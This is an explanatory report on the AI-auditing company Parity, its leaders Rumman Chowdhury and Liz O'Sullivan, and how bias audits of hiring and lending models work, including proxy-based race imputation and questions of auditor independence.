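# Liz O'Sullivan, Parity and the practice of algorithmic auditing

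## Parity, Liz O'Sullivan and what an algorithmic audit is

Parity was a New York company that examined other companies' artificial intelligence (AI) systems for bias and risk, and sold software to help those companies do this themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, until then head of responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, founded it in November 2020. About two months later, Twitter hired her and her team. Liz O'Sullivan, a cofounder of the AI-monitoring startup Arthur but not of Parity, took Parity over in 2021. It was still operating under that name in November 2022. O'Sullivan went on to run a company called Vera, which may be Parity renamed.

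Parity's business was algorithmic auditing, which means examining an automated system, its data and its use to find out whether it works as claimed and whom it may harm. A system that works as claimed can still do harm. A lending model, for example, can predict defaults well across all applicants and still refuse far too many creditworthy people from one small group, because errors about a small group barely change the average. So an auditor has to check more than overall accuracy, and often has to examine the data the model was trained on and the purpose its owner uses it for.

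### Who does the auditing

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European AI regulation, classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the company that made the system. The company's own staff carry out first-party audits. Its contractors, such as large consultancies or specialist firms, carry out second-party audits. Independent organisations that have no contract with the company carry out third-party audits.

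Twitter's check of its photo-cropping program was a first-party audit. In October 2020 users complained that the program favoured lighter-skinned faces over darker-skinned ones and cropped women differently from men. Twitter promised to act and later began showing most photographs uncropped. Its own staff, by then led by Chowdhury, investigated the old program for bias and published their code so outsiders could repeat the analysis, as she explained in Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*. Publishing the code partly fixes an obvious weakness of first-party audits, which is that the company being audited also controls what gets published.

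The recruitment-software company Beamery engaged Parity to do a second-party audit of its models (Beamery, 2022). Gender Shades, a 2018 study, is a well-known example of a third-party audit. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products without a commission from the makers and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

The terms also have an older meaning. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on American audit policy, describes a convention in which the second party is a customer or someone the customer hires. For example, a city that wants to buy facial recognition might have the product tested for bias first. The third party is a supposedly independent auditor engaged for the job, typically working to a standard fixed in advance. Under this convention, a hired firm can be a third party, but academics and journalists who test a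 system uninvited don't count as auditors. Beamery called Parity's work a "third-party audit", as many people in the industry would, but that label hides the fact a reader most needs, that the auditor was working for the company it examined. Classifying audits by the auditor's contract keeps that fact clear, and makes the Beamery audit second-party.

### From Chowdhury to O'Sullivan

Chowdhury's time at Parity was short. MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics?* (2021) still presented the company as her new venture on 15 January 2021. By Tech Brew's chronology, Twitter "acqui-hired" her team around that time, meaning that it took on the startup mainly to get its people. Chowdhury said that Parity was doing well and that she had not been looking for a job. She decided to join Twitter when her lead investor asked what she wanted to have done in five years. She wanted to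 influence the direction of a young field, and few companies touched as many people as Twitter.

Parity then re-incorporated under new leadership. In May 2021, O'Sullivan left both Arthur and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York civil-liberties nonprofit where she was technology director. According to *Responsible AI Systems & Experiences (RAISE)*, a University of Washington notice for a talk she gave that autumn, she left "to take over" Chowdhury's Parity, and the announcement came in June. It is unclear who ran the company between January and May.

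The name Parity has since caused some confusion. Chowdhury later set up Parity Consulting and the Parity Responsible Innovation Fund, neither of which is the company O'Sullivan ran. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists both in its profile *Dr. Rumman Chowdhury*.

### What Parity sold

Chowdhury designed the product around a problem she knew from Accenture, where clients often could not tell whether their models were working as intended, partly because their data scientists, lawyers and executives did not understand one another. Her team went back and forth between these groups, and auditing a single model could take months. MIT Technology Review reported that Parity's tools were meant to cut this to a few weeks. The software first helped a client decide what to audit for, such as bias or legal compliance, and then recommended ways to address the issue. Parity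 was only a few weeks old at the time, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of the time saved.

At Twitter, Chowdhury built a manual procedure that worked in much the same way. The people responsible for each model answered questions about it, and their answers determined whether it was classed as high, medium or low risk. Her team then worked with them to test the model for the issues the questions had raised. She told Tech Brew that she wanted to add structure to a process that already existed.

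O'Sullivan kept the idea of translation and made it more specific. In an interview with Aatresh and Hoffer in *Artificial Intelligence's Past, Present, and Future*, she said Parity's platform had one side for "the people creating risk" and another for the people managing it. The first group are the developers who build a model. The second are the staff whose job is to limit harm and legal exposure, and who need to translate technical findings into likely consequences. She saw a "brick wall" between a finished model and its use in the business, because companies could not predict how the model would fail and were too scared to go ahead.

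American banking guidance separates building a model from checking it by dividing the work among three groups: the team that develops the model, a separate team that reviews its risks, and the auditors. O'Sullivan (2021), in *Feedback on Draft NIST Special Publication 1270*, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that if any of the three rejects the model, the developers have to rework it, and that the whole process can take many months. Five days later, O'Sullivan (2021), in *Response to AI Risk Management Framework RFI (NIST-2021-0004)*, added that most of the banks and health insurers Parity had worked with used a jumble of tools and procedures, which varied even within one corporation. Reviews were inconsistent, and developers were unsure what they had to do to pass. A shared record of each model and its tests would plausibly help, though less at a company whose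 managers did not want to know the results.

In the second letter, O'Sullivan also called Parity "model governance" technology and distinguished it from "observability" tools such as those from Arthur, her previous company. Observability tools monitor a model's behaviour once it is in use, while governance tools organise the decisions around the model: who has to approve it, against which standard, and on what evidence.

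In September 2021, O'Sullivan thought companies could already find bias but lacked a reliable answer to what they should do next. She called that answer the "holy grail" and wrote that Parity hoped "to ultimately bring [it] to life in our platform". She told Aatresh and Hoffer about software that "tries to show you", from data, which process would produce the fairest and most accurate version of a given model.

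A bank that used Parity's platform to check its own model was doing a first-party audit with bought tools. When Parity's staff tested a client's models and reported on them, as they did for Beamery, Parity was doing a second-party audit. Descriptions of the company vary between selling tools and doing audits. The CNAS profile calls Parity under Chowdhury an "audit platform company", while Computer Weekly in 2022 called it under O'Sullivan an "independent algorithmic auditing firm". Parity may well have shifted its emphasis from tools to services over those two years, but two labels are weak evidence of that.

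### Jiahao Chen and the research behind Parity

Much of the research Parity relied on came from Jiahao Chen, a former research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who went into banking in 2017. He joined Capital One expecting to work with the latest neural networks, but the first models he put into use were based on decades-old statistical methods. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023), this was because banking rules require models that people can understand and that the bank can prove non-discriminatory before use. Chen started a responsible machine learning group at Capital One, then became a director of AI research at JPMorgan Chase.

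Parity's first letter to NIST cites eight works that he wrote or co-wrote, on subjects that include model governance in banks, measuring bias when nobody has recorded the applicants' race, and the gap between the promised and actual results of bias-removal methods. The second letter cites three of the eight again. O'Sullivan told Aatresh and Hoffer that she "really saw a clear path forward" only when she met Chowdhury and Chen.

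Chen's résumé on Peerlist's *Jiahao Chen* says he left JPMorgan in October 2021, a few weeks after the letters, to become cofounder and chief technology officer of an unnamed startup. The Singapore biography, which doesn't name the startup either, adds that it worked on employment decision systems and won its first substantial customer within six months. Responsible AI LLC's *About Jiahao*, from his later consultancy, lists Parity Technologies among his employers and Beamery among the organisations that have sought his expertise. Together, these sources strongly suggest that the startup was Parity. If so, "cofounder" must refer to the re-incorporated company, since Chowdhury had founded the original almost a year before Chen joined.

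Chen did not stay long at Parity. According to Responsible AI LLC's *About Responsible Artificial Intelligence LLC*, he began the consultancy in September 2022, about two months before Beamery announced that its audit was complete. It is unclear whether he worked on that audit as an officer of Parity, as a consultant, or as both in turn. By April 2025 he was director of AI and machine learning at New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation (Singapore Conference on AI, *Jiahao CHEN*, 2025).

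### What O'Sullivan brought from Clarifai and Arthur

O'Sullivan came to auditing from the commercial side of AI, with a degree in philosophy. At Clarifai, a company that trains software to recognise what is in pictures, she ran annotation, the work of labelling images for a model to learn from. She told Aatresh and Hoffer that Clarifai once sent out a set of images to be labelled with film-style ratings, to train a model that would flag unsuitable content. The annotators marked fully clothed same-sex couples holding hands or kissing as X-rated. They were in India, where homosexuality was illegal at the time, and nobody at Clarifai had thought about that difference.

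The episode matters for auditing because an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Such a test compares a model's answers with the ground truth, the answers the tester treats as correct. Here the labels used as ground truth were faulty, so a model that had learned to call those couples indecent would have matched them and scored well. Only someone who examined the labels and asked who had made them, and under what assumptions, could have found the fault.

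O'Sullivan applied the same reasoning to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will offend again. She said an auditor with full access could probably find some measure by which COMPAS looks fair. But its questionnaire includes questions such as whether a person has struggled to pay bills, which in her view "criminalize poverty", and comparing outcomes would not remove that judgment from the inputs.

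She left Clarifai in 2019 in protest at its work on a military drone-imagery project, and helped found Arthur, which monitors clients' models while they are in use. In UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI*, she said companies were releasing AI with "their fingers crossed", and pointed to a hiring algorithm at Amazon that discriminated against women and a system in Michigan that led to false fraud accusations against some 40,000 people. Monitoring can show when the results of a single audit no longer hold, which can happen even if the model stays the same, because the people it judges may change. She brought this view to Parity, telling Aatresh and Hoffer that "you cannot ever cure a model of bias" and can only commit to reducing it continually. She made some of her best-known remarks on auditing while at Arthur, before she had Parity's services to sell.

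### The end of Parity, and Vera

In 2022 O'Sullivan became one of the first members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House and Congress on how to encourage the use of AI and limit its risks, according to a biographical note from Northern Kentucky University. She was still chief executive of Parity that November, when Computer Weekly reported on the Beamery audit.

After that the name stops appearing. Vera's website carries Cambo and O'Sullivan's essay *Whose "Human Values" Will AI Express?*, written a few weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and places a post titled "Why we're building Vera" before it. If both posts first appeared there, the new name was in use by about the start of 2023. But a company can move old posts to a new site and retitle them, so a firmer latest date for the change is 5 October 2023, which *Vera*, an entry in Parsers VC's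 investment directory, gives as the date of a $2.7 million funding round.

A good deal of evidence suggests that Vera was Parity renamed. O'Sullivan led both, and she has elsewhere said that she left Arthur in May 2021 to cofound Vera. Vera's earliest post offers "an AI governance platform", which is what Parity was. The Web Radar's *Vera*, another directory entry, dates the company to 2020 and describes a platform that brings in people from different teams to assess a model's risks. Parsers VC gives the date as 2021. Both dates would fit if Chowdhury founded Parity in 2020 and O'Sullivan took over in 2021, though such directories make mistakes.

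On the other hand, Vera's *About Us* lists O'Sullivan's work at Arthur and S.T.O.P. but not Parity. When AlleyWatch asked how Vera began, she talked about herself and her cofounder, Justin Norman, and did not mention Parity. Vera also called its 2023 funding "pre-seed", a term for a startup's earliest money, although Chowdhury's Parity had already had a lead investor. Vera most likely grew out of the re-incorporated Parity, with a new cofounder and, before long, a new product. It remains unclear whether Vera is legally the same company.

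The product changed. Vera's software sits between a company's staff or customers and the AI models they use. It blocks or redacts requests that contain personal data, passwords or attempts to trick the model, and it checks the model's replies against the company's policies before anyone sees them. A later feature, model routing, chooses a model for each request to control cost, delay or risk. VentureBeat's *Vera AI launches 'AI Gateway' to help companies safely scale AI* reported that Vera released the combined system as its AI Gateway in October 2024. The gateway is closer to the live monitoring O'Sullivan had sold at Arthur than to an audit, because it intervenes in each exchange as it happens and gives no outsider a finding about whether the system treats people fairly.

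Vera's current state is harder to establish. The latest press coverage listed in the Parsers VC entry is of the AI Gateway launch. Norman has since left for a research post at the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Org's *Justin N*.

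## How Parity audited an AI system, step by step

Beamery's software helps employers find, recruit and keep staff, partly by recommending candidates for jobs. Parity finished auditing Beamery's AI around the start of November 2022. O'Sullivan described the procedure in a Computer Weekly interview, *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias*, which is the fullest public account of how Parity worked. She switched between describing the Beamery audit and Parity's usual practice, so the interview is a better guide to Parity's general method than to what it did at Beamery.

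### Whether AI suits the task

O'Sullivan said Parity began by asking whether AI could do the job at all, and whether the company had the expertise and data practices to use it. A couple of prospective clients were already calculating the right metrics for their models, but Parity concluded that AI either could not do what they wanted or was wrong for the setting.

Comparing outcomes between groups can miss this problem. Given enough candidates, a hiring tool that scored them at random would select every group at nearly the same rate. It would look unbiased, but it would be useless to the employer and treat applicants arbitrarily.

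*Response to AI Risk Management Framework RFI* (O'Sullivan, 2021), the second of Parity's two letters to NIST, gives the example of exam software that claims to detect cheating from eye movements. Blind students' eyes don't move in the way the software was designed for, and gaze habits differ between cultures. More data would not fix the software if eye movements are poor evidence of cheating. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, 2021) cites a review of research on detecting COVID-19 with AI, a field that had produced more than 2,000 papers. The reviewers found no potential clinical value in any of the papers they assessed. Some researchers had mixed children's and adults' pneumonia data in their control groups.

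### Interviews with builders, users and people affected

Parity then interviewed developers and users of the system, and people affected by it. O'Sullivan said the interviews uncovered risks that Parity would otherwise have missed and helped it decide what to measure.

Interviews are especially important when a person makes the final decision. That person may add bias, even though companies often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard. Suppose a tool recommends 50 men and 50 women, and the recruiter meets 40 of the men and 20 of the women. Testing the tool alone would not reveal the disparity. According to O'Sullivan, people interpret a machine's output differently depending on their background, job and incentives, and some trust machines far more readily than others do.

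She also said that only interviews can measure this, which seems too strong. A recruiter may not realise that he treats men and women differently, or may not admit it. If the employer keeps both the recommendations and the recruiter's decisions, an auditor can compare them directly. Interviews are more useful for finding out why the two differ.

Beamery's software shows recruiters how much weight it gave to skills, seniority and industry experience. That should make a bad recommendation easier to challenge, but *Beyond Fairness Metrics* cites studies in which explanations made people rely on a model too much. An auditor would want to know whether the explanations helped Beamery's customers challenge bad recommendations or made them rely on the software too much.

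### Data and features

Parity next traced the model from data collection to live use. It listed the model's features, the pieces of information the model uses, and looked for known or possible proxies for protected groups. It then measured each feature against those groups to find unexpected correlations. An auditor can check features this way before the system is used to make decisions about anyone. The checks can also point to the cause of a gap between groups, while outcome figures only show that the gap exists.

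A correlation alone does not show whether a feature should be removed. Fluency in Spanish correlates with ethnicity, but some jobs require it. Testing features one at a time can also miss combinations. For example, a candidate's school, postcode and hobbies might together predict race well even if each is a weak predictor alone. So the auditor still has to test the model's outputs.

O'Sullivan advised recruitment companies to be much more selective about what they feed a model. Many scrape large amounts of text about job seekers from the internet, and proxies are hard to separate out once they are in a model that nobody can inspect. Beamery said it concentrated on skills and avoided details such as where someone went to school. O'Sullivan thought this made auditing easier, although the auditor has to allow for the different words people from different cultures may use to describe the same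 skill.

### Ground truth and test data

Parity also checked how a client defined ground truth. In the second NIST letter, O'Sullivan described a model that predicts which members of a health plan will need preventive care. The company could check the model's predictions against later emergency hospital visits. If it lacks those records, it may use another model's estimate of each member's health instead. If both models make the same errors, the measured accuracy will be high even though the predictions are wrong.

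The choice of test cases is another source of error. Developers commonly train a model on a random 80% of their records and test it on the remaining 20%. In the first letter, O'Sullivan wrote that this is often "woefully inadequate". If 1,000 records include 20 people from a small group, the test set will contain about four of them, and a single decision will change their selection rate by 25 percentage points. A random split also cannot show how the model will treat people unlike those in the records.

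She recommended building test sets deliberately, with extra cases from small groups and unusual situations. She acknowledged that choosing whose outcomes to include introduces its own bias, because developers may forget people unlike themselves.

Some auditors have used test data with no visible connection to real applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits published under New York City's hiring-tool law. It found that some auditors using test data had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. It also found test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

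### Live predictions and repeat audits

Finally, Parity examined the predictions the model made about real candidates. This can expose problems that arise only in use, for example when an employer applies the tool to a kind of job its developers never tested.

An audit is only a snapshot, so O'Sullivan wanted companies to repeat it regularly and compare the results with those of the previous audit. Computer Weekly reported that Beamery had committed to further auditing by Parity. In its own announcement, Beamery promised only to "evaluate, and consider" further audits as the rules became final.

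All of this goes faster if the company has kept records. O'Sullivan wanted an "audit trail" showing who asked what questions and when. At an auditing conference that November, Gemma Galdon-Clavell of the auditing firm Eticas said that companies don't write down why they do things, so an auditor who sees the finished model can't find out how it was made. Jacob Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, said that firms often don't know whether their training data contains personal information.

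In the first NIST letter, O'Sullivan argued that documentation should also put design choices into plain English, so that lawyers, managers and the people a model judges can understand its limits. She added that documentation matters for fairness tests that check whether a decision would have changed if the person had belonged to another group, because nobody can run those tests properly without knowing how the data arose and what the system did to it.

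### What Beamery published

Beamery announced the end of the audit on 1 November 2022 and offered customers a summary, but the announcement contained no findings. Beamery's leaflet *Explainable AI* says that an unnamed third party audited its Talent Match model and the data used to train and validate it. Beamery also offers a downloadable summary of audit results on a page that does not name the auditor. That page mentions generative AI, so it may well refer to a later audit.

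Without Parity's figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the software selected different groups at similar rates or how Parity handled candidates whose race or sex was unknown. It is also unclear which proxies Parity found, whom it interviewed, and whether Beamery changed anything as a result.

By 2024 Beamery was using a different auditor, Warden AI, whose software connects to Beamery's platform and tests it continuously. Warden compared outcomes between groups and tested whether the system's decisions would change if a person's sex or ethnicity were different. Beamery (2024) reported no significant bias on either characteristic and put the results on a public dashboard. These results can't replace Parity's, since the software may have changed between the two audits and Beamery didn't mention any interviews in its announcement.

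### Measuring bias when nobody recorded race

To compare groups, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, but often nobody has recorded this. American lenders have to collect applicants' race for mortgages but are generally not allowed to require it for credit cards or car loans. Asking everyone has problems too, because some people decline to answer, and a record of someone's sexuality, for example, can put that person in danger.

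Auditors and regulators therefore use imputation. In both NIST letters, O'Sullivan warned that the errors can be large enough to reverse a result, so that a model appears to favour a minority when it does the opposite. An invented example shows how this can happen. A lender receives 200 applications from two districts:

| | Minority applicants approved | Majority applicants approved | All applicants approved |
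|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 40 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 59 of 100 |
| District 2 | 2 of 20 | 52 of 80 | 54 of 100 |
| Both | 42 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 113 of 200 |

The lender approves 42% of minority applicants and 71% of majority applicants, a gap of 29 percentage points. If the auditor cannot see anyone's race, and knows only that District 1 is mostly minority and District 2 mostly majority, she might label everyone by district. The "minority" approval rate would then be 59% and the "majority" rate 54%, so the minority would appear to be favoured by five points. This happens because the 19 approved majority applicants in District 1 raise the apparent minority rate, and the 18 rejected minority applicants in District 2 lower the apparent majority rate.

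Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is less crude. It uses surnames as well as addresses, and produces a probability for each person instead of assuming that everyone in a district belongs to one group. Census data shows how common each surname is within each racial group and where members of each group live. BISG combines the two with Bayes's rule, on the assumption that, among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated:

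odds of being minority, given surname and district = odds given district × (frequency of the surname in the minority ÷ its frequency in the majority)

In District 1, the odds that an applicant belongs to the minority group are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, based on address alone. If the applicant's surname is four times as common in the majority as in the minority, the odds fall to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. In District 2, an applicant with the same surname starts at odds of 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 16, or about 6%.

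The auditor must then turn these probabilities into approval rates. She can set a threshold, label everyone above it and discard the rest. Or she can use the probabilities as weights, counting an applicant as, say, 0.8 of a minority applicant and 0.2 of a majority one. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen, Kallus and colleagues proposed weighting and proved that it gives the right answer in large samples if race and approval are unrelated among people with the same proxy data. The invented lender breaks that condition, approving 50% of minority applicants and 95% of majority applicants in District 1. Weighting by district alone gives approval rates of 58% for the minority and 55% for the majority, so the minority still appears to be approved more often when it is actually approved less often. Surnames might improve the estimate, but an auditor who never sees anyone's race could not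 tell by how much.

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race. They used location alone as the proxy, because the public data omits surnames. Labelling by threshold exaggerated the disadvantage of Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated it. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

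The usual error from hard labels was exaggeration. With only two districts, labelling by district reverses the result only if the mostly minority district has the higher overall approval rate. Mostly minority neighbourhoods in America tend to be poorer and to have lower approval rates, which pushes the estimate towards exaggeration instead. O'Sullivan cited this study to support her warning about reversals. In her first letter she wrote that the wrong sign "is measured", but five days later she wrote that it "can be measured", which is the version the evidence supports.

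### Why Parity wanted uncertainty reported

O'Sullivan asked NIST to make a statement of uncertainty part of every bias measurement. She cited *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), which proved that proxy data generally cannot determine the size of a disparity. The paper recommended calculating every value consistent with the data and reporting the whole range.

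The invented lender approved 59 applicants in District 1. Only 20 of the district's applicants were from the majority, so at least 39 of those approvals, and possibly all 59, went to minority applicants. In District 2, minority applicants received between 0 and 20 of the approvals. Across both districts, the lender therefore approved between 39 and 79 of the 100 minority applicants, and the rest of the 113 approvals went to the majority. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 35 points in the majority's favour to 45 points in the minority's. The true gap is 29 points in the majority's favour, but the auditor has no way to identify it within that range.

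A better proxy would narrow this range, but more applications of the same kind would not, because the range comes from missing information about applicants' race. If surname and address together identified everyone's race correctly, the range would shrink to a single number. Even a wide range can be useful if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the auditor can then report a disparity without knowing its exact size.

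According to Kallus and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Hiring audits can also be missing demographic data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for.

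### Hidden subgroups and refused loans

Complete labels can still be too broad. O'Sullivan objected to the category "Asian", which combines Chinese, Indian and Southeast Asian people despite large differences in their economic circumstances. If a lender approves 90 of 100 Chinese applicants and 30 of 60 Southeast Asian applicants, its combined approval rate is 75%, and an auditor who looks only at that figure may see nothing wrong. But splitting the groups further makes each one smaller and its rate less reliable. She wanted auditors to choose the groups for each use according to who might be harmed.

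Lending has a further problem, known as reject inference. A bank finds out that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower defaults, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It therefore cannot directly calculate how often it turns away creditworthy people, or whether it does so more often in one group than another. O'Sullivan pointed out that the bank would have to approve some applicants who its model predicts will default and see whether they repay. That costs money, so few banks are likely to do it voluntarily. Employers have much the same problem, since they rarely find out how a rejected candidate would have performed.

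### Why correcting bias is harder than finding it

In the first letter, O'Sullivan named several toolkits for measuring and reducing bias: IBM's, Microsoft's and Amazon's products and a package called Aequitas. She wrote that the correction methods such toolkits had popularised often fail in practice. One reason she gave was overfitting, which happens when a method adapts to accidents in its training data. For example, a toolkit might adjust a model until the gap between two groups disappears, but if one group has only 20 people in the data, the adjustment may not work for other people in that group. She also wrote that the methods were designed for yes-or-no decisions, while many business systems do something else, such as ranking candidates.

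She cited two research papers for this claim, one co-written by Jiahao Chen, and otherwise relied on Parity's experience with clients. She said "often" but gave no failure rate, and Parity hoped to sell a better solution. But her advice to test any correction on new data before claiming that it worked does not depend on how often the toolkits fail.

Companies may not be following that advice. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 software practitioners with experience across 23 countries. They found that teams checked fairness inconsistently, documented it poorly, and often ranked it below deadlines and model performance. These findings suggest that many teams would not notice if a correction had not worked. The interviews don't show whether today's toolkits work better than those of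 2021.

### COMPAS: passing the test with the wrong questions

A system can also have good data and pass a fairness test but still rely on the wrong questions. O'Sullivan objected to COMPAS for this reason, because she thought its questionnaire penalised poverty. She expected that some metric would make it look fair, which is plausible because fairness metrics can conflict. Boufaied and colleagues note that if COMPAS's high-risk predictions are equally reliable for Black and white defendants, its error rates for the two groups cannot also be equal.

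She told Aatresh and Hoffer about a question on shoplifting as well as the one on struggling to pay bills, though the form's exact wording may differ. Suppose half the Black defendants and half the white defendants in a court are poor, and the questionnaire adds two points to every poor person's risk score. The extra points raise both racial groups' average scores equally, so a comparison by race doesn't reveal them, even though they make every poor defendant look more dangerous.

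Parity's procedure gives an auditor several chances to notice this. She could read the questions, ask defendants how they understood them, or check whether the answers track income as well as race. These checks can't show whether a question is fair to ask. Struggling to pay bills may help predict another arrest, but a court could still decide that it should not count against anyone. O'Sullivan said that spotting such questions takes expertise and care, and admitted that "to some degree, I just know them when I see them", so another auditor might not flag the same ones.

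## Who sets the standard, and how independent a paid auditor can be

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In January 2021 it publicised an audit by ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The publicity annoyed other auditors, including O'Sullivan.

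### What ORCAA examined at HireVue

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The employer interviewed the top candidates, rejected the bottom ones and had a person review the rest. ORCAA left out the customised assessments that HireVue builds to predict outcomes such as a new employee's sales.

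ORCAA relied on documents and interviews. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system could fail and what that would mean for them. It did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited ORCAA's access. In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* she said that HireVue's scientists had supplied every analysis ORCAA asked for. Much of the technical evidence therefore seems to have come from the company being audited.

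HireVue was setting aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little to score automatically. The audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than others, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". After checking that its training data contained enough short answers, HireVue began scoring them automatically. This closed the gap in how often each group went to a human reviewer, but it does not show that anyone got a fairer score. ORCAA also acknowledged that it had taken HireVue's word for which fixes were in place.

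In a Fast Company article that Low (2021) reposted, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of using a partial quotation to suggest that ORCAA had cleared its assessments in general. The quoted sentence in ORCAA's report begins "The assessments" and follows a warning that this was "not a comprehensive audit". HireVue's press release replaced "The" with the company's name. HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* also called the audited assessment "representative", although ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business.

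HireVue replied that the report was public and that its press release had stated the audit's scope. But readers had to accept a legal agreement before downloading it. Engler wrote that the agreement barred him from sharing the report, so he could not quote the passages he thought HireVue had misrepresented.

O'Sullivan, then at Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning ORCAA's work into marketing, though she called the work "very thoughtful". ORCAA was in a poor position to correct the record. Its own notice, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue for the report, and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

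### Access to code at pymetrics

Another hiring-software company, pymetrics, hired Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. HR Brew reported that his team spent three months in 2020 examining the system's data and quality checks and trying to make it fail. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) adds that the team examined the code and tested it on deliberately biased data.

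Wilson's team also checked compliance with the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass a test, the women's impact ratio is 0.93, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Wilson could therefore check things that ORCAA had to take on trust. But he did not test whether the software picked people who would be good at the job, and said he wasn't qualified to. ORCAA checked only whether HireVue's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. HireVue hired a separate firm to study whether high scorers did better work.

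Access to the code did not make Wilson's team independent either. When pymetrics advertised the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and several of its employees had co-written the paper. Judged by the auditor's contract, it was a second-party audit, like ORCAA's. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a nonprofit that trains AI auditors, told HR Brew that work like this was "a consulting gig".

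### How a client can influence its auditor

The company being audited pays the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one, a practice accountants call opinion shopping, and an auditor known for strictness may lose work. Chowdhury, then Parity's chief executive, worried in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that startups under pressure to grow would approve weak audits.

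Some auditors promise that their fee does not depend on the result, as BABL AI does in its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) of Eightfold's hiring software. This promise rules out a bonus for a pass, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists stronger measures, including having the government select auditors and making them legally liable for false assurance.

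A client that chooses the scope can keep its worst systems out of the audit. HireVue is not a clear example, since ORCAA had asked it for a "challenging" case, but the public still learned nothing from the audit about HireVue's other assessments. Rules that fix in advance what an audit must cover would help, if the auditor can also see the necessary data. O'Sullivan complained that companies used trade secrets to keep algorithms "in the dark", while Chowdhury thought it unfair to make them share all their data and models. Giving the auditor confidential access would largely address both concerns.

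Control over publication may matter most to outsiders. The Markup reported that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports. Chowdhury said she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before public release. Refusing protects an auditor from pressure to soften her wording, but the company can hire someone else. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* would let the client see the report first, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions. Auditors make mistakes, so this seems reasonable as long as the auditor decides which corrections to accept. A legal duty to publish would protect strict auditors better than individual refusals.

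Finally, the client may buy other services from the auditor. An auditor that has advised a company on fixing a model may have to judge its own advice, or may soften a finding to protect a larger consulting contract. The usual safeguard is to ban auditors from selling both audits and consulting to the same client.

### Parity's own position

Parity faced several of these pressures in its work for Beamery. Beamery approached Parity for the audit and, according to Computer Weekly, committed to more audits, so Parity could expect further work. Beamery also announced the audit without publishing findings. Parity sold software as well as audits, but it is unclear whether Beamery bought the software or which company set the audit's scope.

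O'Sullivan praised Beamery in the announcement as a company that "genuinely cares about minimising unintentional algorithmic bias". ORCAA ended its HireVue report similarly, calling the audit evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias". Auditors can test a system but not whether a company cares, and statements like these are useful mainly for marketing. O'Sullivan's praise is also hard to reconcile with what she had said about HireVue less than two years before. But nobody appears to have accused Beamery of misquoting its auditor.

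O'Sullivan told Computer Weekly that auditors have an obligation to society not to go easy on clients, and that leniency doesn't help the client either, because hidden problems grow into bigger risks. The second argument is good when the client expects to be caught, but weaker when the people harmed are rejected applicants who never learn why, since the client may then face few consequences.

It also assumes that clients want to know. O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason she lost work was lawyers' fear of losing "plausible deniability". O'Sullivan called the same problem a catch-22, in which a company that finds a fault takes on extra liability, though she thought the worry had eased by 2022. Her reply explains why an honest auditor is worth hiring, but outsiders would need to see Parity's findings to tell whether it was honest.

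### Judgement or fixed criteria

O'Sullivan distrusted audits that consist only of numbers. She told Computer Weekly that averages over very large groups can "cover up harm". She put more weight on interviews, and told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the signals from data are "almost the least interesting thing" in an audit.

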